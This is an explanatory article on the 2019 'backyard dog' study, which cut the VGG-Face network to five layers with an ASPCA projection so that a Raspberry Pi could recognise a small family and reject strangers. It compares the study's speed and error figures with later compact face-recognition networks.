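# Gorban, Mirkes and Tyukin's "backyard dog" study of how deep a convolutional network needs to be

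## What is the "backyard dog" problem?

In *How Deep Should be the Depth of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Gorban, Mirkes and Tyukin kept the first five layers of a large face-recognition network, added one new layer, and ran the result on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The shortened network took less than a second per image to tell a "family" of ten people from strangers. The rate at which it mistook family members for strangers and the rate at which it mistook strangers for family members added up to less than 6% on average.

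The "backyard dog" of the paper's subtitle knows its household and barks at everybody else, which is roughly the job Gorban, Mirkes and Tyukin set for the network. They posted a first version of the paper in May 2018. The journal *Cognitive Computation* published the final version online in August 2019 and included it in its 2020 volume. The two versions differ in places, including in the reason for choosing that large network.

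Alexander Gorban, Evgeny Mirkes and Ivan Tyukin were mathematicians at the University of Leicester in England. Gorban had held a chair in applied mathematics there since 2004, according to his International Neural Network Society profile, *Alexander Gorban*. He died on 21 September 2025. DAMDID's *Alexander N. Gorban*, a memorial page from a conference dedicated to him, groups the backyard dog paper with his work on training neural networks, which went back to 1987. He also worked with Tyukin on AI systems that make mistakes after release. Retraining a large system to fix each error is close to impossible, so they developed quick corrections that leave the system unchanged. They called an already trained system of this kind a "legacy" system, and the backyard dog study also starts from a legacy network.

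### Layers and features

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional neural network processes that grid through successive layers of small filters. Each filter is a block of numbers, called weights, that slides across the image. At each position, the computer multiplies every weight by the number underneath it and adds up the products. A large sum means that this patch of the image resembles the filter's pattern, which might be an edge running from dark to light. One filter produces one grid of sums, a layer with many filters produces a stack of grids, and the next layer runs its own filters over that stack. Between layers, the computer typically replaces negative sums with zero. Without some such step, all the layers together would be mathematically equivalent to a single layer.

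Training adjusts the network's weights over many labelled examples until its final outputs come close to the right answers.

A layer's features are the numbers it outputs for an image. In the network that Gorban and his co-authors shortened, the first layer has 64 filters, each covering three by three pixels in three colours. These filters have 1,728 weights in total and produce about 3.2 million features for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Features in later layers depend on larger patches of the image, because each filter there combines results from several neighbouring positions in the layer before. Gorban and colleagues write that deeper features are, as a rule of thumb, more robust, but computing them takes more memory and time. This trade-off leads them to ask how deep a network needs to be.

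Pooling layers shrink the grids by summarising neighbouring values, and have no weights. In fully connected layers, which usually come last, every output depends on every input. People count depth in layers, often only those with weights, and "deep" has never meant a fixed number. Facebook's DeepFace had six layers with weights, and the Oxford network that the study shortened has sixteen.

### How ordinary face recognition works

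Developers can't train a face recognition network with one output for every person if it is meant to work on anybody, because nobody can collect photographs of everybody. They therefore design the finished system to compare two photographs and determine whether they show the same person.

The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. Training moves the points for photographs of one person closer together and the points for different people further apart. In an example from FutureLearn, an online-course provider, an image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours has 196,608 numbers, and the network might reduce it to 512. The system compares images x and y by computing the distance ρ(x, y) between their points. It reports the same person if the distance is below a threshold ε and two different people if it is above.

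This works for people who were not in the training data, which makes it attractive but also makes such a system hard to check. The system has to be right about faces that are new to both the network and its developers, and a test set can include only a small fraction of them.

Gorban and his co-authors thought the published scores for face recognition systems were too optimistic because developers were reporting accuracies of 98% and more on a few benchmark collections, while evidence was mounting that the systems did worse on populations underrepresented in the training data. The paper puts the error rate of trained human experts on unfamiliar faces at 20%, and the systems' error rate on those populations at about the same level.

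Gorban, Mirkes and Tyukin asked who needs the general system. They argued that the highest accuracy in the broadest range of conditions may not always be necessary or even desirable, and that a shortage of data or computing power may put it out of reach. The argument about need is the stronger one, because data and hardware improve, and the figures above describe systems of the late 2010s. But the same few people would still pass a device by a front door every day, even if a perfect recogniser for all of humanity existed.

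### The task

The paper defines the "backyard dog" problem using a set FM of family members and an image q of some person p. Given q, the network must return p's identity if p belongs to FM and the label "stranger" otherwise.

A system can fail at this in three ways. It can take a family member for a stranger (a false rejection), take a stranger for a family member (a false acceptance), or mix up two members of the family. Gorban, Mirkes and Tyukin mainly measure the sum of the false rejection and false acceptance rates, which is the error rate of what they call the "friend or foe" task. Mixing up family members does not count towards this sum, although the definition of the problem requires the network to tell them apart.

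Other researchers call this task open-set or watch-list recognition. In *Open-set Face Recognition for Small Galleries Using Siamese Networks*, Salomon, Britto and colleagues (2021) distinguish it from the older tasks of verification, which compares two images, and closed-set identification, which picks the best match from a list and assumes the person is on it. Open-set recognition doesn't assume this. According to *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026), open-set work on faces still has no standard terminology or protocol, so an informal name like "backyard dog" is less unusual than it may seem.

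A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much easier the backyard dog's task is than general recognition. A general system has to be right about any two people on Earth, which is about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ pairs if the world's population is 7.6 billion, the figure used in the paper. The backyard dog never has to tell two strangers apart, so only pairs that include a family member matter. For a family of ten, there are 45 pairs within the family and about 76 billion pairs of one member and one outsider. This reduces the number of distinctions by a factor of about 380 million.

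A small family also makes false matches less likely, because there are fewer people a stranger could resemble. Suppose that a stranger has one chance in a thousand of passing for any given member, and that these chances are independent. With ten family members, about 1% of strangers get in, compared with 63% for a list of a thousand people. A list that long is realistic for other uses. *Watchlist Challenge* (2024), a competition built on photographs of college students, has a list of a thousand.

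Real measurements show the same pattern. Salomon and colleagues, who also took their features from the Oxford network, tested a system that only reported whether a face was on a list, without naming the person. One of their collections held photographs of 83 people. They measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen image of a listed person scores better than a randomly chosen image of an outsider (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). The area was 0.98 with a tenth of the 83 people on the list, or about eight, and 0.86 with nine tenths on it. This is one method on one collection, and Salomon and colleagues admit that their method scales badly, but eight people is about the size of the family in the backyard dog study.

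The strangers are the hard part, because there are billions of them and the people who build the system will have seen hardly any. Gorban and his co-authors call separating friends from strangers a binary classification problem, much easier than the original one. It does involve fewer distinctions, but their description slightly understates the difficulty. An ordinary two-class problem comes with decent samples of both classes, whereas here one class is ten people and the other is everyone else. A threshold that rejects every stranger in a test may still accept a stranger who wasn't in it.

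Researchers who work on open-set recognition have made much the same complaint. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (2017) warns that good results take more than a threshold on raw pairwise similarity. It tested this on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of 13,233 photographs. By then people considered it easy to tell whether two photographs in the collection matched, but the task was still "quite challenging" when the system also had to reject people who were not on its list. Thresholds can also become outdated. According to *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, even the more refined methods remain sensitive to changes in image quality and in who is on the list. A household camera would face both changes, since image quality drops at dusk and the list changes when the family grows.

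### The hardware

The definition also requires the network to reach its decision within a given time, on given hardware, using no more than a given amount of memory. These limits distinguish the backyard dog problem from open-set recognition in general.

Gorban, Mirkes and Tyukin used a Raspberry Pi 3B for the case study, with a four-core 1.2 GHz processor and 1 GiB of memory. They allowed the network at most 300 MiB of that memory. In the 2018 version, they also limited processing time to one second per image on a single core and gave smart homes as the intended use.

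The memory limit restricts the size of the network. At four bytes per weight, 300 MiB holds about 79 million weights (derived), with no room left for the features, which must also be in memory while the network runs.

### The network they started from

The legacy network was VGG-Face, which Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced in *Deep Face Recognition* in 2015. VGG stands for Oxford's Visual Geometry Group. They trained the network on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people, then the largest collection of faces outside companies such as Google and Facebook, and it scored 98.95% on the Labeled Faces in the Wild benchmark. Oxford University Innovation's *VGG-Face*, the university's licensing page, presents it as a way to turn a photograph into a vector that encodes the person's identity. This use matters here because the network also produces features for the faces of people it was not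 trained to name, and other researchers can build on those features without training a large network of their own.

VGG-Face has about 144 million weights, so at four bytes each it needs roughly 550 MiB (derived), nearly twice the memory limit. It was also far too slow on the Pi, taking more than a minute per image. Its developers recommend running each face through the network thirty times, using three sizes, five crops per size, and both the original and mirrored version of each crop. If the Pi followed this procedure, it would take more than half an hour to check one visitor (derived).

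In the 2018 version, Gorban, Mirkes and Tyukin say they started with VGG-Face because of its uniform structure. Parkhi and colleagues had described its architecture as simple and "without any embellishments", and its convolutional layers all use the same three-by-three filters. This suits an experiment on depth, because cutting the network at different points changes mainly the number of layers and not the kind. In the journal version, Gorban and colleagues add that they compared VGG-Face with DeepFace and several versions of Google's FaceNet, and deliberately chose the largest and slowest candidate.

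The two reasons are compatible, but the second affects how to read the results. Three of the FaceNet versions had only 7.5 million weights, about 30 MiB, and already fitted the memory limit, although every candidate took longer than 1.2 seconds per image. Choosing VGG-Face, the network furthest over the limits, is a demanding test of whether a method can bring a network within them. It also leaves the most to cut, so the savings look bigger than they would for a network already designed to be small.

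## How does the method shorten a trained network?

Gorban, Mirkes and Tyukin call their method "shallowing". It keeps the early layers of VGG-Face as Parkhi and colleagues trained them and adds a new layer whose weights are calculated directly. According to Mirkes (2020), in *Artificial Neural Network Pruning to Extract Knowledge*, researchers first proposed using a trained convolutional network without its final layers to generate features in 2006. Gorban and colleagues tried cutting the network at several depths.

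### Where to cut

Gorban, Mirkes and Tyukin removed the fully connected layers first. Unlike a sliding filter, a fully connected layer only works with a fixed number of inputs. In VGG-Face, the first one takes 25,088 features, which the preceding layers produce from an image of 224 by 224 pixels. From an image of 64 by 64 pixels, they would produce 2,048 (derived). Without the fully connected layers, developers can choose the image size. The fast version on the Raspberry Pi used 64 by 64 pixels.

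This first cut also removes about nine tenths of the network's weights (derived). The remaining convolutional layers take up about 56 MiB, well within the memory limit, so further cuts are mostly to save time.

Gorban and colleagues then kept the first 5, 10, 17 or 24 layers. They count 37 layers in the full network, but only 16 of these have weights. *Learned Features are better for Ethnicity Classification* (2017), which reuses VGG-Face, gives the full layout. The network has five convolutional blocks, with two, two, three, three and three convolutional layers. A step that replaces negative numbers with zero follows each convolutional layer, and each block ends in a pooling layer that halves the grid's height and width. If each of these steps counts as a layer, the first four blocks end at layers 5, 10, 17 and 24, which is where Gorban and colleagues cut the network.

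"Five layers" means two convolutional layers, two steps that remove negative numbers, and one pooling layer. With the new layer on top, the shortened network has three layers with weights. The cuts at 10, 17 and 24 layers keep four, seven and ten convolutional layers.

### From features to sixty numbers

For a 64 by 64 pixel image, the first block outputs a 32 by 32 grid for each of its 64 filters, or 65,536 features in total. Placed end to end, these features form one vector, which three operations turn into the network's output.

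The first step is to subtract the mean vector, the average of these vectors over the training photographs. All faces have a lot in common, and the subtraction leaves only what distinguishes this image from the average one. The second step is to divide the vector by its length, so that every image becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. This discards the size of the difference and keeps its direction. Two of Google's FaceNet networks use the same step.

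The third operation, the new layer, multiplies the vector by a matrix V with 60 rows. Each row produces one output number, a weighted sum of all 65,536 features. A feature from the first block depends on a patch of only six by six pixels (derived), too small to contain both an eye and the mouth. Only the new layer combines distant patches, so any information the shortened network extracts about the face as a whole has to come from that layer. Each weight in the layer also applies to a fixed position in the image, so faces presumably need to be lined up in roughly the same way.

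### How ASPCA finds the weights

The rows of V come from advanced supervised principal component analysis, or ASPCA. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which a set of points varies most. It takes no account of who is in each photograph, so it may pick a direction that mainly reflects lighting. ASPCA uses the names. It looks for directions that put images of different people far apart and images of the same person close together, by maximising

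D_C = D_B − (α/k) Σ D_Wi

Here D_B is the mean squared distance between the projections of two images of different people. D_Wi is the mean squared distance between the projections of two images of person i, and the sum runs over all k people in the training set. The number α sets the penalty for spreading out one person's images.

A small example, not from the paper, shows the difference. Suppose each image has two features. Person A's two photographs are at (0, 0) and (0, 4), and person B's are at (2, 0) and (2, 4). The task is to keep one axis and drop the other.

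The points vary more vertically (a variance of 4) than horizontally (a variance of 1), so ordinary PCA picks the vertical axis. On this axis, A's photographs land at 0 and 4, and so do B's, so it is impossible to tell the two people apart.

With α = 1, ASPCA picks the horizontal axis, where A is at 0 and B is at 2. On that axis, every photograph of A is 2 away from every photograph of B, so D_B = 4. Each person's own photographs coincide, so the penalty is 0 and the score is 4. On the vertical axis, the four pairs of photographs of different people have squared distances of 0, 16, 16 and 0, so D_B = 8. But each person's own two photographs have a squared distance of 16, so the score is 8 − 16 = −8.

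The penalty is essential here. With α = 0, the vertical axis would score higher, 8 to 4, and it stays ahead until α reaches 0.25. Mirkes, Gorban and Zinoviev (2016) also include this weaker version, without the penalty, in *Supervised PCA*, the code for the method, and credit it to Yehuda Koren and Liran Carmel. It pushes images of different people apart and ignores pairs of images of the same person. The code treats all these methods as ways of weighting pairs of points, and ordinary PCA gives every pair the same weight.

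### Why the calculation is "non-iterative"

Gorban, Mirkes and Tyukin stress that their method is non-iterative. Ordinary training runs through the data many times, changing the weights slightly at each step. ASPCA doesn't need to, because its best solution has a known form.

For a single direction v of length 1, the squared distance between images x and y along v is (v·(x − y))², or vᵀ(x − y)(x − y)ᵀv. D_C is a weighted sum of these terms over all pairs of images, with positive weights for pairs showing different people and negative weights for pairs showing the same person. Since v is the same in every term, the sum equals vᵀQv, where Q is a symmetric matrix computed from the training images.

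An eigenvector of Q is a direction that Q stretches, shrinks or flips without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which Q scales it. By a standard result in linear algebra, vᵀQv is largest when v is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The best 60 mutually perpendicular directions are the eigenvectors with the 60 largest eigenvalues, and these become the rows of V. In the example with A and B, Q has 4 and −8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the two scores are its eigenvalues.

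Software that computes eigenvectors usually repeats steps internally, but the developer doesn't have to tune a learning rate or worry about a random starting point, and the calculation can't get stuck on a second-best answer. "Non-iterative" describes only a single calculation with fixed settings. Gorban and colleagues still had to repeat it for different values of α and compare different numbers of outputs to find the combination with the lowest error. The range of α is 0.1 to 2 in the preprint and 0.9 to 2.3 in the journal version. The best five-layer network had 60 outputs and the best 17-layer network had 70.

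D_B is an average of squared distances, so pairs that are already far apart contribute most to it. This is a weakness of the objective because the errors come from pairs of people who look alike, and a projection can score well while leaving their vectors very close together. Scaling every vector to length 1 limits the problem, since no two vectors can then be more than 2 apart. Mirkes and colleagues also provide versions of PCA that give distant pairs less weight, but the backyard dog study did not use them.

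### Recognising a visitor

The finished system stores the network's output for each family photograph. When a new image q arrives, it computes Out(q), the 60 numbers for that image, and finds the distance to the nearest stored photograph:

d(q) = min ‖Out(q) − Out(r)‖, over all stored family photographs r

If d(q) is greater than a threshold t, the system reports a stranger. Otherwise it gives the name of the person in the nearest photograph. In the example above, suppose t is 0.5. A new photograph that lands at 0.3 on the horizontal axis is 0.3 away from A, so the system names A. One that lands at 1.1 is 0.9 away from B, the nearer of the two, so the system reports a stranger.

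Lowering the threshold t makes the system reject more strangers but also more family members. For each family they tested, Gorban and his co-authors chose the t that minimized the sum of the two error rates, the share of strangers accepted and the share of family members rejected.

The rule makes it easy to change who is in the family. Gorban and colleagues computed the mean vector and the projection from photographs of 404 people, none of whom were in the test families. So a household could add a member by running a few photographs through the network and storing the results, without new training, although t might need adjusting. The stored results for ten people with 39 photographs each, about the average in the study's database, would take up less than 100 kilobytes (derived).

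Because the system relies on the single nearest photograph, each extra picture makes it more likely to recognise its owner in poor light or at an odd angle, but also more likely to mistake a stranger for the owner. One blurred or badly cropped picture could let in people who look nothing like the family.

### How big is the result?

The table gives sizes for images of 64 by 64 pixels. The figures follow from the standard VGG layout and assume the new layer takes every feature as a separate input and has 60 outputs. Convolutional parameters include the weights and one added constant per filter.

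| Layers kept | Convolutional layers | Features | Convolutional parameters | Weights in the new layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 65,536 | 38,720 | 3,932,160 |
| 10 | 4 | 32,768 | 260,160 | 1,966,080 |
| 17 | 7 | 16,384 | 1,735,488 | 983,040 |
| 24 | 10 | 8,192 | 7,635,264 | 491,520 |

Together with the mean vector, the five-layer network needs about 4 million numbers, or 15 MiB, which is about a thirty-sixth of the size of the original network. Its features come from the first five layers of VGG-Face, but around 97% of the numbers are in the new layer.

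Of the four networks, the versions with 10 and 17 layers are both smaller than the five-layer one. Deeper cuts keep more filters, but each extra pooling layer shrinks the grids, so the new layer needs weights for fewer features. Cutting at five layers saves time because the Pi has far fewer filters to run.

Image size matters as much as depth. With the original 224 by 224 pixel images, the first block would output 802,816 features, and the new layer alone would need 48 million weights, or about 184 MiB (derived).

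### Truncation and other kinds of pruning

Pruning means removing parts of a trained network. Mirkes lists six pruning tasks, one of which is removing the last layers and using the rest as a feature generator. Others include removing inputs, neurons or filters, storing weights with less precision, and limiting the number of connections per neuron, which he uses to make networks explainable.

For these other tasks, the developer usually estimates how much the network's error would change without each element, removes the least important one, retrains the network, and repeats these steps until the error gets too large. For convolutional networks, Mirkes recommends removing whole filters, because removing single weights breaks up a very regular calculation and can make it more complicated.

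Truncation requires no such estimates and no retraining of the layers that stay. It is quick, but crude in that it keeps every filter in those layers, whether or not the filter helps to recognise the family. A developer could also truncate the network first and then prune the remaining filters.

### Correcting errors afterwards

In the conclusion of the journal version, Gorban, Mirkes and Tyukin suggest further reducing the shortened network's errors with "correctors", quick fixes for legacy systems that they developed in other work. They left this to future research, so the backyard dog results don't include correctors.

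If the system keeps mistaking the postman for the eldest son, a corrector can override that answer. A corrector is a small separate program that watches for this one situation. Lowering t might also keep the postman out, but it would turn away more of the family, and retraining could introduce new mistakes. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, require a corrector to be simple, to leave the system's existing skills intact, to learn without repeated training, and to allow new fixes that don't undo earlier ones. Its classifier separates likely errors from normal operation, and a new rule supplies the answer for the cases the classifier flags. One labelled error can be enough to build the classifier, according to *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021).

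The classifier can be a single linear function. The developer first centres the data and rescales them so that they spread about equally in all directions. If the error is at point x, the classifier flags a new point y whenever the inner product (x, y) is greater than c(x, x), where c is a threshold below 1. This cuts off the region furthest out in the direction of x.

Such a cut would often catch the wrong points as well in two dimensions, but it rarely does in many dimensions. *Blessing of dimensionality* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2018) explains that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular, so their inner product is close to zero. For points spread evenly through a ball in n dimensions, the chance that a cut made for one random point also catches another given point is less than (1/(2c))ⁿ. With c = 0.8, this limit is 39% in two dimensions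 and less than one in a trillion in 60 (derived), which is why the number of outputs matters to the proposal.

Real faces don't spread evenly. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues tested the idea on Labeled Faces in the Wild, using 57 components of FaceNet features. With c = 0.8 and all vectors scaled to length 1, 29% of the photographs could not be separated from all the others. Most failures were between pictures of the same person, and only 37 photographs (0.3%) could not be separated from pictures of other people. The data behaved like evenly spread points in about 14 to 27 dimensions. The shortened network's 60 outputs probably also behave like points in fewer than 60 dimensions.

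The postman is also harder to remove than a random point. The system accepted him because his photograph was close to one of the son's, so a cut that removes him may remove some of the son's pictures too.

In *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016), Gorban, Romanenko and colleagues applied a corrector to another network, a pedestrian detector. With a single linear function, they removed more than ten false alarms in one video without losing any correct detections. When they removed more, they began to lose correct detections too. The test data had 2,000 dimensions, according to Gorban and Tyukin, far more than the backyard dog's 60 outputs. But a corrector can use any signal inside the system, so one built for the backyard dog could also use the 65,536 features the network computes before the projection.

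## How fast and how accurate were the shortened networks?

Gorban and colleagues tested the networks on LITSO654, a public database they had prepared, with 25,402 face photographs of 654 people. They picked 327 people at random for fitting the mean vector and the ASPCA projection, and kept the other 327 as possible family members. They then moved anyone in the second group with fewer than ten photographs to the first. They drew 100 random families of ten from the rest, and moved the people not chosen for any family to the first group too. This left 404 people for fitting the projection and 250 for the families.

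The 100 families had ten members each, drawn from 250 people, so each person belonged to four families on average (derived). Because the families overlap, they are weaker evidence than 100 families with no members in common.

### Speed on the Raspberry Pi

The times below are for a C++ program on one of the Pi's four cores. Gorban and colleagues reserved the other three for finding the face in the camera picture and other household jobs, so the times don't include face detection. The multiplication counts for the shortened networks are calculated from the standard VGG layout and leave out the new layer, which adds at most 4 million.

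| Layers kept | Image size (pixels) | Multiplications (millions) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (full network) | 224 × 224 | 15,475 | 65.9 (estimated) |
| 24 | 64 × 64 | 1,140 | 5.69 |
| 17 | 64 × 64 | 762 | 3.66 |
| 10 | 64 × 64 | 385 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 64 × 64 | 158 | 0.70 |

Gorban and colleagues did not time the full network on the Pi, where its weights alone would have exceeded the memory limit. They estimated 66 seconds by timing a reduced network and scaling the result up by the amount of arithmetic. The estimate is plausible because it implies about 235 million multiplications per second, and the four measured networks ran at 200 to 239 million (derived). At the slowest of those rates, the full network would take 77 seconds.

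The five-layer network took 0.70 seconds, compared with 65.9 for the full network, which makes it 94 times faster (derived). Cutting layers accounts for the smaller part of that gain. The 24-layer network was about 12 times faster than the full one, mostly because its input image had 12.25 times fewer pixels. Going from 24 layers to five made the network another 8 times faster.

Neither smaller images nor fewer layers would have been enough alone. With 224 by 224 pixel images, the five-layer network would need between eight and nine seconds (derived). With 64 by 64 pixel images and all 13 convolutional layers, the Pi took 11.3 seconds in TensorFlow, a standard software package for neural networks. Although TensorFlow apparently used all four cores, it was slower than the C++ program, taking 7.2 seconds for the 24-layer network.

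Speed depended heavily on the software. On a laptop, the full network took about 0.7 seconds per image in MatLab and more than 7 seconds in TensorFlow. That tenfold difference was larger than the speedup from cutting the network from 24 layers to five on the Pi. In the 2018 version, Gorban and colleagues expected the C++ program to run at least three times faster after a simple change to let it use more cores.

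### Error rates

The table gives the average false rejection and false acceptance rates over the 100 families in percent, and the sum of the two rates for the worst family.

| Layers kept | ASPCA | False rejection | False acceptance | Sum | Sum, worst family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | no | 4.13 | 1.09 | 5.22 | 11.01 |
| 17 | no | 7.65 | 1.75 | 9.39 | 17.22 |
| 10 | no | 10.82 | 3.64 | 14.46 | 22.57 |
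| 5 | no | 6.52 | 2.01 | 8.53 | 15.14 |
| 17 | yes | 2.46 | 0.81 | 3.27 | 6.02 |
| 5 | yes | 4.30 | 1.48 | 5.78 | 10.22 |

Without ASPCA, the error rises from 8.53% at five layers to 14.46% at ten, and only the 24-layer network has a lower error than the five-layer one. Gorban and colleagues don't explain why the error doesn't fall steadily with depth.

ASPCA removed about a third of the error at five layers and about two thirds at 17 (derived). With ASPCA, the five-layer network came close to the accuracy of the 24-layer network without it, in an eighth of the time. The 17-layer network with ASPCA was the most accurate of the six, but it took 3.66 seconds per image, far over the one-second limit.

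Each row of worst-family figures probably describes a single family, although the paper's formula takes the maximum of each error rate separately. For 24 layers, the "maximal" false acceptance rate is 0.01%, which can't be a true maximum because the average is 1.09%. The row must instead describe the family with the largest sum of the two error rates, for which a strict threshold kept out nearly every stranger but rejected 11% of family images.

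The rate of the third kind of error, mixing up two family members, is also hard to determine from the results. For the five-layer network with ASPCA, the reported rate is 4.39%, almost the same as the false rejection rate of 4.30%. The two rates are nearly identical for the other networks too, and the mix-up rate is never lower. By the paper's definition, a further 4.39% of family images would have got the wrong name. More likely, the reported figure counts every family image that the system failed to name correctly, including the rejected ones. Real mix-ups would then come to 0.09%, and the system would almost always correctly name the members it accepted.

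### A day at the front door

Suppose a camera takes 100 pictures of family members and 20 of strangers each day. At its average error rates, the five-layer network with ASPCA would raise about four false alarms a day and accept a stranger's picture about twice a week (derived). For the worst family, those figures would be about eight a day and nearly three a week.

This assumes that each rate is a share of its own group, so that 4.30% means 4.30% of family images. Gorban and colleagues define the rates only as fractions of errors "in testing", which could also mean shares of all test images. That reading is unlikely, because the ten family members are only 4% of the 250 people in the test group. If the test used everybody's photographs, false rejections could not make up 10.82% of all images, the rate reported for the ten-layer network.

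Pictures from the same visit are also not independent. If a stranger resembles the eldest daughter, the network may accept five pictures of that stranger in a row and then accept no other stranger for a month.

Adding the two rates gives a percentage point of false alarms the same weight as a percentage point of accepted strangers. Equal weighting is convenient for comparing networks, and it may be about right for a camera that only sends a message to somebody's phone, but few households would choose it for a lock.

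### How mild was the deterioration?

In the abstract, Gorban and colleagues write that their method drastically reduces depth "at the cost of mild performance deterioration". The results don't show how much accuracy was lost by shortening the network, because they didn't test the full network on this task. The full network scored 98.95% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, but that test compares pairs of photographs and involves no family or list, so the score can't be used as a baseline for the shortened networks.

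The closest comparison is between the two networks with ASPCA. Cutting the depth from 17 layers to five raised the sum of the errors from 3.27% to 5.78%, an increase of 77% (derived), and false acceptances rose by slightly more. The loss is small in percentage points, but a household would see nearly twice as many mistakes. The results include no 10-layer or 24-layer network with ASPCA, so it is unclear whether 17 layers was the best depth.

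The reported error rates are best cases. Gorban and colleagues chose the threshold t separately for each family, using the same images on which they then reported the errors. They also picked α and the number of outputs by the average error over the test families, but this probably matters little, since it set only two numbers for 100 families. The choice of threshold is a more serious problem because a real household has to set its threshold before the strangers arrive, perhaps using photographs of other people, which may not give the best value for its own visitors.

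The paper also doesn't say clearly who the strangers in the test were. A later version describes the 404 people used for fitting the projection as "non-family members", which suggests that they also played the strangers. If so, the projection was fitted to their faces, and the reported false acceptance rate would be misleadingly low. The test was fairer if the strangers were the other 240 people in the test group, whose faces were not used in the fitting.

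The test families also had many stored photographs, about 39 per person if they were typical of the database. The test presumably left out the picture being checked, since a picture's distance to itself is zero and including it would mean the system never rejected a family member. A family that stored only five photographs per person would probably get more false alarms.

In the journal version, Gorban, Mirkes and Tyukin add a warning not to confuse these error rates with performance in more general face recognition.

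### Small general networks

The 94-fold gain is relative to the slowest network that Gorban and colleagues considered. They estimated that NN4, the smallest FaceNet network, would need 1.21 seconds on one core of the Pi. NN4 takes images of 96 by 96 pixels and already fitted the memory limit. The five-layer network is about 1.7 times faster than NN4 (derived), which is useful when the limit is one second but a modest gain for giving up general face recognition. The more accurate 17-layer network would be three times slower than NN4.

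Nobody ran NN4 on the 100 families, so it's not known which of the two would make fewer errors.

In April 2018, a month before the first version of the backyard dog paper, *MobileFaceNets* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) presented an even smaller general face-recognition network, with 0.99 million weights and a 4 MB file. It scored 99.55% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, higher than VGG-Face, whose file is about half a gigabyte. On a phone with a Snapdragon 820 processor, it took 24 milliseconds per face using four threads.

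MobileFaceNet cuts most of its weights by splitting each convolution into two steps. An ordinary filter covers all the grids from the previous layer at once, so with 64 grids coming in and 64 going out, three-by-three filters need 36,864 weights. A split convolution first runs one small filter over each grid, then combines the grids' values at each position. These steps need 576 and 4,096 weights, about an eighth as many in total (derived).

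Chen and colleagues also changed how the network summarises its last grids. Standard mobile networks average over all positions, which gives the corner of the picture as much influence as the middle of the face. MobileFaceNet learns a weight for each position instead. It ran twice as fast as MobileNetV2, the general-purpose network whose building blocks it uses, and scored 99.28% against MobileNetV2's 98.58% when both were trained on the same photographs.

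MobileFaceNet needs 221 million multiplications per face, compared with about 162 million for the five-layer network including the new layer (derived). If the Pi 3B processed both at the same rate, MobileFaceNet would take about one second. This estimate is rough because split convolutions often run more slowly than their multiplication count suggests. But on this estimate, a general recogniser would still be close to the limit that the backyard dog was meant to meet by giving up generality.

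Shallowing's one remaining advantage was that it required less training. Chen and colleagues trained their best network on 3.8 million photographs of 85,000 people, while the ASPCA projection needed photographs of 404 people and a single calculation. This matters mainly to developers who have to build a small network rather than download one. Gorban and colleagues expected their method to also work on compact designs such as MobileNet, but left this to future work.

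Compact face recognisers have improved since then, mostly on harder tests. *EdgeFace* (George, Ecabert and colleagues, 2023) combined convolutions with transformer layers, which can relate distant parts of a face directly. It also replaced large weight matrices with products of two thinner ones. For example, a 500 by 500 matrix has 250,000 weights, while a 500 by 100 matrix and a 100 by 500 matrix have 100,000 in total. The network has 1.77 million weights, and EdgeFace variants ranked first among networks with under 2 million weights in a 2023 competition.

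EdgeFace needs fewer calculations than MobileFaceNet but was no faster on a phone. In *FaceLiVT*, Setyawan, Sun and colleagues (2025) suggest that replacing one matrix with two thin ones can slow a network down, because the phone has to perform an extra step. Their successor network is both fast and accurate. The table shows results for an iPhone 15 Pro that Setyawan, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FaceLiVTv2*. IJB-C is a harder benchmark than Labeled Faces in the Wild. The IJB-C score is the share of genuine matches a network accepts when it also accepts one in 10,000 false matches.

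| Network | Weights (millions) | Labeled Faces in the Wild (%) | IJB-C (%) | Milliseconds per face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet | 0.99 | 99.70 | 94.70 | 0.77 |
| EdgeFace-XS | 1.77 | 99.73 | 94.85 | 5.82 |
| FaceLiVTv2-S | 4.62 | 99.78 | 95.99 | 0.54 |
| FaceLiVTv2-L | 8.52 | 99.80 | 96.59 | 0.71 |
| ArcFace (ResNet-50), a large network | 43.6 | 99.78 | 96.81 | 3.76 |

On Labeled Faces in the Wild, scores are already close to the maximum, and the small networks match the large one. Even on IJB-C, FaceLiVTv2-L scores only 0.22 percentage points lower than a network with five times as many weights.

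Small or blurred faces are still difficult, which matters for a camera that films visitors from across a garden. On TinyFace, a collection of low-resolution photographs, the smallest FaceLiVTv2 network ranked the right person first in 46.1% of cases and MobileFaceNet in 42.3%. A VGG-Face network, which is an older and larger design, did so in 30.4%.

Benchmark scores also don't guarantee good results with a particular group of people. Trivedi, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Classroom Attendance*, retrained 13 networks to recognise 100 students and tested them on 400 pictures. Five of them, including the largest EdgeFace network, each got one picture wrong (derived). EdgeFace-XS, the version in the table above, identified 80.5% of the pictures correctly, while a smaller version reached 95.25%. Every picture showed a known student, so the test didn't measure how the networks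 handle strangers.

*Sustainable Face Recognition on Low-Power Devices with VQ-VAE Embeddings* (Chronis, Papadopoulos and Varlamis, 2026) reports a test closer to the backyard dog's. On a Raspberry Pi 4, MobileFaceNet took 12 milliseconds per face and a 107 MB FaceNet network took 70 milliseconds. The Pi 4 is newer and faster than the 3B, and the software differs too, so comparing these times with 0.70 seconds doesn't isolate the effect of the network. Still, a general recogniser is now fast enough for a door camera.

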